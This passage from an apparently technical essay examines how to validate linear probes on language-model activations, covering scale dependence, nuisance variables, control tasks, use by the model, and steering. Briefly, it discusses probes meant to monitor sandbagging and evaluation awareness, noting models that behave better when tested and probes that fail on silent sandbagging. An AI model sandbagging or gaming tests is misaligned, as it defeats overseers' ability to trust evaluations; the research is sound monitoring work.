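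When neither group dominates, the order of the means always depends on the scale, because a larger share of A exceeds one threshold and a larger share of B exceeds another. If a transformation is very steep at the first threshold and almost flat everywhere else, each group's mean depends almost entirely on the share of its scores above that threshold, so A has the higher mean. A transformation that is steep at the second threshold instead gives B the higher mean.

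Even when one group has the higher mean probe score and a good AUROC against another, a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can reverse the order of the means. Scores of 1, 9 and 9 beat scores of 4, 5 and 5 in six of nine pairings, an AUROC of 0.67, and have a higher mean, 6.3 against 4.7. After taking logarithms, the second group has the higher mean. Researchers who compare average probe scores should therefore plot both cumulative distributions and check whether the curves cross. In small samples the curves will often cross in the tails by chance, and then the data don't settle whether the order of the means depends on the scale.

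Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, and he admitted that they often lead to fruitful results. He thought they were in error to the extent that the scale's steps were unequal. Statisticians have objected more strongly to restricting analyses by scale type. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software adopted the types and ignored long-standing criticisms of them. Their complaint seems compatible with the argument about means.

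 Anyone may compute an average of probe scores, and the difficulty begins only when they draw a conclusion about the target from it.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued for years about the same problem with happiness survey answers rather than probe scores. Respondents say whether they are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare group averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such data almost never show which group is happier on average.

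Their argument against the standard method runs roughly as follows. The ordered probit model assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that the answers cut the curve into intervals. But the scale on which happiness has this shape is itself an assumption. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A seems happier. Now replace every value $x$ by $e^{cx}$, which is strictly increasing for any positive $c$. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

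$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

With $c = 1$, A's average is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and B's is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. In the exponent, the spread term grows with $c^2$ and the mean term only with $c$, so the group with the wider spread always has the higher average if $c$ is large enough. If the happier group also has the wider spread, $-e^{-cx}$ reverses the ranking instead. Only exactly equal spreads prevent a reversal. Bond and Lang also examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed to rank the groups without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of happiness.

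Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, cite this argument only in passing, but their evidence bears on it. They used surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia, with about 700,000 observations, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. They then checked whether the same people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of social and economic variables did, though often by a small margin. The more satisfied people were, the less likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with some curvature.

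Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. The evidence that ratings preserve the order of feelings is good, but the straight line is weaker evidence that equal steps in rating reflect equal steps in feeling, because it relates ratings to the probability of leaving. If that probability rises faster at low levels of satisfaction, and people bunch their ratings in a way that compensates, the line could still be straight.

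In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur found in new experiments that people's use of such scales is only mildly nonlinear. They also re-ran over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. The direction and statistical significance of the effects mostly held up, but their relative sizes did not. Even a modest curve in the scale considerably changed the implied trade-offs, such as how much income would make up for some other loss. An earlier version of the paper notes that Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) showed reversals in real data.

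Averaged probe scores raise the same problem. A survey answer gives only the category a person falls in, but a probe returns a separate number for each input, so a researcher can check directly whether one group's distribution of scores dominates the other's. If it does, and the probe preserves order, Bond and Lang's argument doesn't apply. But if the distributions cross, a higher average doesn't establish that one group has more of the target quantity. The reassuring result about mild curvature may not hold for probes, since it comes from experiments on people filling in questionnaires.

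Kaiser and Oswald's approach does suggest that it would be useful to relate probe scores to behaviour. Suppose a model's rate of refusing requests rose by 2 percentage points for each unit of a probe score, over the whole range. A difference of 3 in the average score would then correspond to a difference of 6 points in the refusal rate, whatever the shape of the distributions. This would make averages meaningful as predictions of refusals, but not as measures of an internal state that supposedly causes them, for the same reason as with satisfaction. Treating a score as more than ordinal always requires outside information.

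### Where order itself gives out

So far we have assumed that the probe preserves order perfectly, but no real probe does. If a probe's score and its target are jointly normally distributed, a probe with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 puts about one pair of inputs in nine in the wrong order, and one with a correlation of 0.76 gets more than one in five wrong. A higher score for one of two inputs is therefore evidence, but not proof, that it has more of the target quantity.

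When scores are noisy, those for larger and smaller amounts of the target may overlap, so we need a weaker definition of preserving order. We can use stochastic dominance, which requires that, for any two amounts of the target, the score for the larger amount should be at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as the score for the smaller one. This condition does not depend on the scale of the scores, whereas whether the average score rises with the target can.

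In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a finding that is purely about order. They studied multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on four tasks with ordered labels: a person's age band, the severity of diabetic eye disease in a retinal photograph, the decade of an old photograph, and the aesthetic quality of a picture. Their linear probes gave each label its own score, and they compared the number of the predicted label with the number of the true one. With a prompt designed for the task, the Spearman correlation was at least 0.756 in all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, and reached 0.938 for age. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from any layer on the test images.

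The labels give only an order. Retinal disease has five grades, from none to the most advanced, and the step from mild to moderate need not equal the step from moderate to severe. The eight age bands are also unevenly spaced. The midpoints of the first and second bands are 4 years apart, while those of the fifth and sixth are 12 years apart. The study also reports the average number of steps between the predicted and true labels, which treats all steps as equal. Errors in age could be converted into years, but the retinal grades have no such unit.

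A probe may also preserve order only over a certain range. A probe fitted to people born between 1850 and 1950 might give nearly the same score to everyone born after 1980, in which case its scores can't be used to tell who among them is younger. Its Spearman correlation over all birth years could still be high, because most pairs would include someone born earlier.

Order may also hold within each context but not between contexts. For example, a sentiment probe might give two-star and four-star reviews scores of 3 and 7 in English, but −4 and 1 in French. It ranks the reviews correctly within each language, but scores the two-star English review above the four-star French one. Each language then has its own function $\varphi$, so the pooled scores don't rank the reviews correctly.

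The multimodal models were sensitive to context. For the retinal images, the probes reached correlations of 0.255 to 0.365 when the prompt was neutral. When the prompt listed the grades and asked for one of them, newly fitted probes reached 0.756 to 0.758. Li, Liu and colleagues also built a system that uses linear readings from several layers to correct the model's answers. When they trained it with the detailed prompt and ran it with a bare one, without retraining, its accuracy for Gemma-4 on the retinal images fell from 92 to 49 per cent. Always answering that there is no disease would have scored about 73 per cent. Accuracy is a stricter test than order, so the ranking may have survived better than the labels did, but a researcher could not assume that it had.

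Finally, some quantities have no single order to preserve. Compass directions of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but a scale that runs from 0° to 360° puts them near opposite ends. Starting the scale somewhere else moves the break without removing it. A score that varies smoothly with direction must give the same value to at least one pair of exactly opposite directions, because the difference between a direction's score and its opposite's changes sign over a 180° turn and so must be zero somewhere along the way. Two probes, one for how far north a direction points and one for how far east, can together recover the direction, although neither preserves an order of directions. The digits that Sun and colleagues read as angles around a circle are a similar case.

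## Whether the score tracks the intended quantity

A probe can rank restaurant reviews perfectly by what customers thought of the service and still respond to what they thought of the food. Klein shows this with an example in which $T$ is 1 if a review is positive about the service and 0 if it is negative, and $N$ is defined the same way for the food. $T$ is the target and $N$ is a nuisance, a property distinct from the target that may correlate with it. Klein compares a probe that returns $T$ with one that returns $T + 0.5N$.

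| Service | Food | Score $T$ | Score $T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 1 | 1 |
| positive | positive | 1 | 1.5 |

Both probes score every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if a customer had liked the food better and felt the same about the service, only the second probe's score would change. The second probe gives different scores to reviews with the same service sentiment, and AUROC can't detect this because it only compares reviews from different classes.

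A test with more than two levels is stricter. Suppose service sentiment has five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A review at level 0.25 with good food now scores 0.75, higher than a review at level 0.5 with bad food. These ordering errors occur whenever the nuisance moves the score by more than the smallest step between levels. If all ten combinations of service and food are equally common, the Spearman correlation between score and service is 0.82, but the AUROC between the lowest and highest levels is still 1.

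Even a graded test works only if the test data include customers who liked the food but got poor service, or disliked the food but got good service. If customers liked the food exactly when the service was at level 0.5 or above, the five levels would score 0, 0.25, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The scores would be in the correct order even though a third of their range comes from the food.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

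Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed, because they often want to measure things they can't observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that the evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the intended quantity. Klein draws on Cronbach and Meehl (1955) for this idea and on Campbell and Fiske (1959) for the requirement that some of the evidence be discriminant.

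Convergent evidence shows that the score responds to the target. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not depend on some other quantity once we hold the target fixed. We need to hold it fixed because restaurants with good food often have good service too, so even a perfect service score would correlate with food sentiment. We should therefore test whether the score differs between reviews that express the same opinion of the service but different opinions of the food.

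One way to find out is to rewrite a review so that only the nuisance changes, and to run both versions through the model. Klein's measure, which we can call nuisance sensitivity, is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average gap in score between the two classes of } T}.$$

A change in the service score counts as positive if it goes in the direction the training data would suggest, such as upwards when the food improves. The gap in the denominator comes from data in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated. A nuisance sensitivity of 0 means that rewriting the part about the food has no net effect on the service score, and 1 means that it moves the score as far as a change from bad to good service. For example, the score $T + 0.5N$ has a nuisance sensitivity of 0.5.

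### Equally accurate probes with different mixtures

Klein measured this for probes on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. The probes used difference of means, logistic regression with several penalties, and partial least squares, a regression method that first reduces the activations to a few directions that vary with the label. Klein trained probes at seven depths in the network, for a total of 70 per setting. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of the training texts, so most reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

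People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews. A language model edited the other texts, changing the pronouns and names in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models then judged each edit, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which ranged from 41 per cent for the restaurant reviews to 93 per cent for the biographies. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the scores change when neither the target nor the nuisance does. The scores changed little, with a median absolute change of 0.01 to 0.06 on the same scale.

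The table gives the results for Qwen. The last column covers only probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, with an AUROC within 0.01 of it.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |
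| Negative product review | First person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |

The best restaurant probes have excellent AUROC, the usual standard, but changing only what the review says about the food moves their "service" score more than halfway to the other class. For Gemma, the shift ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. A researcher who chose among these probes by AUROC could not tell how much each one mixed food with service. A higher AUROC does not consistently go with a purer score either. In Gemma, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity was −0.61 on restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes were less sensitive, and +0.38 on biographies, where they were more sensitive.

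Convergent evidence also didn't help to choose among the nearly best restaurant probes. When an edit changed the sentiment about service instead of food, all of these probes responded about as much as they should, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between the classes. But their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

In an appendix, Klein reports a further setting where the target was whether an online comment is toxic and the nuisance was whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most of the edits, since swapping the group often changes what a comment claims about it, but the following result does not depend on the edits. The best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.932 on data like its training data, while the nearly best probes had AUROCs of only 0.35 to 0.41 on the comments where target and nuisance disagreed. The nuisance therefore reversed the order, and these probes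 usually ranked a harmless comment about one of these groups above a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

Most of the effect came from the training data. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in good and bad product reviews, so the first person isn't naturally correlated with sentiment. When Klein selected training texts in which the two were correlated, the probes relied on the first person even more than on negation, even though negation really is more common in negative reviews. Without that correlation in the training data, the nearly best probes showed almost no net shift in the biographies and product reviews.

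The restaurant reviews were again the exception. Some of Qwen's near-best probes still had a sensitivity of up to 0.28, and individual scores moved by more than the average because upward and downward changes partly cancelled. Klein attributes this sensitivity to the arrangement of the activations. The directions for food and service sentiment had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a change in one also appears along the other. This overlap is a property of the model, so balanced training data don't remove it.

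These figures are less exact than they look. The two judges often disagreed, and two other language models rated 12 to 22 per cent of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, for instance because the opinion had changed. Rejected restaurant edits gave larger effects than accepted ones, so the filter affects the size of the effect there, though it hardly affects the ranking of the probes. Klein also used only linear probes on two fairly small models and tested one named nuisance at a time, so a low sensitivity to food does not indicate how sensitive a probe is to, say, the length of the review.

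### What control tasks test

The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, that a probe might learn the task itself rather than read off what the activations already make plain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word gets a label at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

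$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels and 71.2 per cent of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network probe got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels may therefore reflect its greater ability to memorise. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was 31.4, perhaps because individual words are harder to recognise from that layer.

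A probe can have high selectivity in this sense even if its score contains a nuisance. Suppose the activations encode only $T$ and $N$, and a linear probe returns $T + 0.5N$. The probe can't learn random labels for individual words from these two numbers, so its selectivity is high, but its nuisance sensitivity is still 0.5. Barez and colleagues write that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe has exploited spurious features. High selectivity leaves this open too, because assigning labels at random destroys the correlation through which a nuisance gets into the score.

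Researchers also dispute whether control tasks measure what they are supposed to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations, and reports that the method scored 74.48 per cent on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that any success on random labels must be due to the probe. But activations usually carry information about which word the model is reading, so the success is partly due to them.

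A control task can, however, target a known nuisance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning recovers the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could just learn to recognise early positions. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still exploit position but nothing else, so any advantage of the real probe must come from differences between activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. This is discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, but only with respect to position.

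### Horses and their backgrounds

Image models make it easier to see what else a probe has picked up. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. They then collected pictures without a horse that the horse probe had misclassified as containing one, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other pictures without a horse. Probes trained this way, without any examples of their object, still detected it with 74 per cent accuracy on average across the 148 objects, compared with 81 per cent for the original probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

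The two directions also had an average cosine of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the object, so a horse probe would largely detect pastures. The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because they chose the second probe's training pictures for their high scores on the first probe, and that choice makes the directions somewhat similar. Those pictures may also include animals that share real features with horses.

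A more direct test was to keep the object and replace the background with a random picture. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, though some of this loss could be due to the artificial look of the edited pictures. The accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, which put them ahead. Choosing the probes with the higher accuracy on the original pictures would therefore have meant choosing those that depend more on the background.

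### Wording and surface cues

In language models, the wording of the researcher's prompts is often the equivalent of the background. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's supposed sense that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect this because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. They usually compute a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use, then compare how well the probe works in models of different sizes.

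Noël wrote six phrases that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around the same task text. For each pair, Noël computed the correlation between probe performance and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the wording for ordinary use could move it from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises with model size, and both of their results lie within the range Noël found.

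A correlation over four models is normally too noisy to mean much, but each pair largely kept its trend when Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts, so the differences between pairs come from the wording. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Averaging over more wordings would make the comparison more reliable, while adding test prompts would hardly help. The shares of variance differed in two other model families, but the wording mattered more than the model in both.

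The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions fitted on different texts with the same pair of wordings had a cosine of 0.9995, while the average cosine between directions from different pairs was 0.37.

The test prompts also differed in format, because the evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real requests from users. Noël found that a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction that responds to format will separate them too. The published measure also takes the best layer and ignores whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well. Noël made such directions by randomly flipping the signs of the differences being averaged, and they scored 70 to 116 per cent of the published values. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format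 Sensitivity?* varies format and context separately and likewise finds that the probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks.

Such a baseline is also useful outside evaluation awareness, because it replaces chance as the standard of comparison. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions, one from the developer and one from the user, and trained probes to predict which the model would follow. Their best probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, which rules out overfitting but little else. They then trained a classifier only on metadata, such as which two instructions were in conflict and the style of the prompt, and it reached 80 per cent. The activations therefore added 17 points over the metadata,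 which is still substantial but much less than the probe's 47-point margin over chance.

Another approach is to remove the cues and measure how well the probe still performs. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for three kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Filtering out text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asks for it, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to sandbag without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation.

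In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious requests falls from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words are removed. The paper treats this as a collapse, but a probe with no information left would score 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked nearly all pairs of malicious and benign requests in the wrong order, so the remaining text must still have differed between the classes, with the probe's scores reversing that difference.

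A drop in performance in such experiments is hard to interpret, because the removed words may be part of what the probe is meant to detect. If we delete every sign of a wish to build a bomb from a request, it is no longer clear that the request is malicious. Negation in product reviews raises the same problem, since "not good" is one way people express a negative opinion. Whether a cue is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to detect. For sandbagging, explicit cues are fairly clearly a nuisance, because a monitor that works only when the model has been told to sandbag, or admits to it, adds little to reading the text.

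### Better validation

Noël's criticism concerns one way of computing a score, not whether models represent being tested. It does not show that probes are useless, and Klein describes the claim as "narrower than" that. The correlation in one of the two earlier findings on model size also fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56, after the one correction Noël could apply to it.

The simplest remedy is to train on data in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated. Where that isn't possible, Klein suggests choosing the probe that does best on inputs where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. This lowered the sensitivity of the chosen Qwen probe from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews, and from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies. Allowing probes that first erase the nuisance's direction from the activations lowered it further, to 0.34 and 0.03.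 The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 without erasure and 0.007 with it.

Klein points out that the selection rule is a stress test, not a measure of validity. A score of $-N$, which ignores the service, ranks the reviews in question perfectly. So does $T + 0.5N$, which gives 1 to a review with good service and bad food and 0.5 to the reverse. The rule detects only a nuisance strong enough to change the order. To find a weaker one, we need to compare inputs with the same target value or edit the text.

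All of these methods also require the researcher to name the nuisance in advance. Passing rules out only the confusions the researcher thought of, so Klein treats it as necessary evidence of validity rather than proof.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A restaurant chain that only wants to find complaints about service may do well enough with a score of $T + 0.5N$, as long as good food and good service continue to go together. But if one of its restaurants hires a better cook, that restaurant's average service score will go up even if the service is no better.

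## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if no nuisance variable affects a probe for service sentiment, the probe may read something the model does not use to write its answers. Philosophers who ground representation in structural correspondence require the system to exploit that correspondence. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns requirements of this kind into tests that researchers can run, at least approximately, on a language model.

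### Information, use and misrepresentation

Suppose that BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", one of Harding's examples, and a researcher suspects that it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some of BERT's activations represent parts of speech. For activations to represent a property, Harding requires that they carry information about it, that the model use this information for its task, and that an activation be able to misrepresent the property for a particular input. She treats these criteria as elements that many theories of representation share, not as a full definition.

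To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to predict parts of speech and checks it on new data. The information that activations $h$ carry about labels $Z$ is the amount by which they reduce our uncertainty about the labels:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

A probe's expected loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to the true label, can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label $Z$ that remains once the activations $h$ are known. If the loss is below $H(Z)$, the activations therefore carry at least the difference in information about the label. For example, if the labels are noun and verb and both are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

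Testing whether BERT uses part-of-speech information requires an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". The researcher changes the activation so that probes for part of speech become less certain, while probes for other properties return nearly the same predictions as before. The intervention has to raise the uncertainty of every probe that could plausibly stand in for BERT's later layers, not just the one the researcher trained, because we don't know how those layers decode the information. BERT uses the information if its judgements then get worse in the way we would expect.

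The last condition matters because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its output may be worse, but the verb still agrees with a singular subject.

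To test for misrepresentation, the researcher pushes the probes' output towards the true label, here "noun", and again leaves other properties alone. If BERT had represented "waltzes" as the wrong part of speech at this point in the network, this "correct" intervention should raise the probability BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical. If the probability stays the same, the mistake probably lies elsewhere.

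### Why a probe should share the model's mistakes

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a thermometer and a rock both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming for 70. The thermostat acts on this representation even when it is wrong. If a draught cools the sensor to 60 when the room is already at 70, the heating still comes on. Someone predicting the heating therefore needs to know the thermostat's reading, since an accurate measurement of the room would mislead them.

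A probe trained on linguists' labels might correctly return "noun" for "waltzes" even if BERT went on to treat the word as a verb. A probe meant to measure how BERT treats the word should return "verb" instead. As with the arithmetic probes, we can tell whether a probe tracks the correct label or the model's treatment of the word only from cases where the model is wrong.

*Causal Tongue-Tie*, a 2026 study, reports a similar split on questions about cause and effect where the evidence goes against common sense. A fixed linear probe recovered the answer the evidence supports about 97 per cent of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answers reverted to common sense and were right only about half the time. The study concludes that the model has a signal it fails to express. The probe's accuracy can't show whether that is right or whether the later layers don't use the information. In either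 case, the probe doesn't measure the answer the model is about to give.

The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own can also depend on the experimental settings. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can locate a vector added to their activations. At one setting, a probe was right 83.1 per cent of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model only 37.7 per cent. When the researchers chose the setting that suited the model's answers, the model reached 89.6 per cent. Testing only the first setting would have made the model look unable to report the vector's location, which it could report quite well.

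*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention success or failure. This seems fair as a point about definitions, and Harding herself allows that a misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes the output worse. But probes still need to be tested on the model's errors.

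### Information that goes unused

Probes may find information the model doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. For example, if every sentence in a training set is in the past tense, a model gains nothing on that task by attending to tense, but its activations may still distinguish past from present.

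In the same year, Elazar and colleagues published *Amnesic Probing*, which tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations with iterative nullspace projection and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing any information can make predictions worse, so they compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same amount of random information. They also restored the property explicitly to see whether performance recovered. Their main finding was that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property for its predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments and got slightly different numbers but the same overall conclusions. It recommends newer erasure methods that remove the target property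 more precisely.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) analyses a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The paper compares the features closest to the probe's direction with those the model relies on. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent and had a Spearman correlation of 0.10. Deleting features that appeared in both changed the model's output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Deleting the same number of features changed it in 6 per cent of cases when only the probe relied on them and in 1 per cent when they were random. Deleting the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

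Part of what this probe reads drives the output, but we can't tell which part from the probe's weights. Tiwari and colleagues recovered many more of the causal features when they also considered how the features activate. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, an earlier study of image networks, reports a similar result. Deleting the most selective units did little damage, and selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This makes sense because deleting a feature or unit that is nearly always close to zero hardly changes the activation.

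A model can also use activations from which probes can barely read the quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. These models process an image in patches and collect what they need for the answer at a separate summary position. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at patches that contain objects with activations from another image affected the model's count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same patches, but replacing their activations had no effect, probably because the model had already moved the count to the summary position. A patch can contribute one object to the total without containing the total, which helps explain the middle-layer result.

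### Detecting, steering and removing

A researcher can use a probe's direction to detect a property, steer the model, or try to remove the property by erasing the direction. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others, as an invented model shows.

Suppose the first number of an activation represents a review's opinion of the service, the second represents its opinion of the food, and the model recommends a restaurant's service whenever the first number is positive. In our training reviews, the two opinions go together, but the food number varies three times as much, so a difference of means gives the direction (1, 3). Now consider two reviews that mention only the service, a good one at (1, 0) and a bad one at (−1, 0).

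| Use of the direction | Result | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | the reviews score 1 and −1 | yes |
| Steer: subtract it twice from the good review | (−1, −6), so the recommendation disappears | yes |
| Remove: erase it from the good review | (0.9, −0.3), so the recommendation stays | no |

Steering works even though the direction consists mostly of food, because a large enough push along it also changes the first number. But erasing the direction removes only a tenth of the service. The direction (0, 1) would do worse, because neither adding nor erasing it could affect the recommendation, even though it detects good service in the training reviews, where food and service agree.

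Removal can also work where steering doesn't. If a model arranges digits around a circle, erasing the plane of the circle would delete the digit, but pushing the activation along a straight line would usually move it off the circle instead of to the next digit.

An intervention may even have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model that had to choose between names and, at its lowest point in training, did worse than chance. The activations contained a direction that separated repeated names from new ones. Subtracting this direction should have raised accuracy if it caused the errors, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the researchers subtracted it once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. The direction affected the model's choices but did not cause its errors.

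For small steps, ordinary calculus shows why steering can fail. If $p$ is the probability that the model expresses some concept, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes it by approximately

$$\alpha\, \nabla p \cdot v = \alpha\, \|\nabla p\|\, \|v\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla p$ is the direction in which $p$ rises fastest and $\theta$ is the angle between it and $v$. The effect is small if $p$ hardly responds to any change at that point, or if $v$ is nearly perpendicular to the changes that matter. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) analyses the effect in terms of the three factors in its title and also adds it up over later words, since some changes affect the output only further on.

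A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that never answered a "rival" truthfully, although a probe could recover the truth perfectly from a direction in its activations. Steering along that direction, in 1,000 trials at each of several strengths, never made the model tell a rival the truth. But the largest push was at most 8.6 per cent of the typical length of an activation, and since the rate of true answers was already zero, the experiment could only have detected an increase. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) has broader evidence of a gap between reading and steering, from six code-writing models. Its probes read information about correctness from all six, but steering along those directions brought no reliable improvement.

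If removing the information a probe reads doesn't change the model's behavior, the result is still inconclusive. The model may hold a second copy in a direction the probe missed, or later layers may restore what was removed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) notes that an unsuccessful search rules out only the interventions tried, and that a successful repair shows what that intervention can do but doesn't establish what caused the failure.

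### What probes and interventions estimate

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace many of these confusions to researchers who never specify their estimand, the exact quantity they want to know. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, the estimand is an association. It asks whether the probability of refusal $y$ depends on the activation we observe:

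$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

An intervention has a different estimand, the probability of refusal when we set the activation to some value $\tilde h$ ourselves:

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h)).$$

A probe can predict refusal from an activation that doesn't cause it if something earlier in the network affects both. Suppose the model detects a violent word and refuses because of it, and the word also affects an activation that later layers don't use. That activation would predict refusal perfectly, but changing it wouldn't change whether the model refuses. Training the probe on more data wouldn't reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the association.

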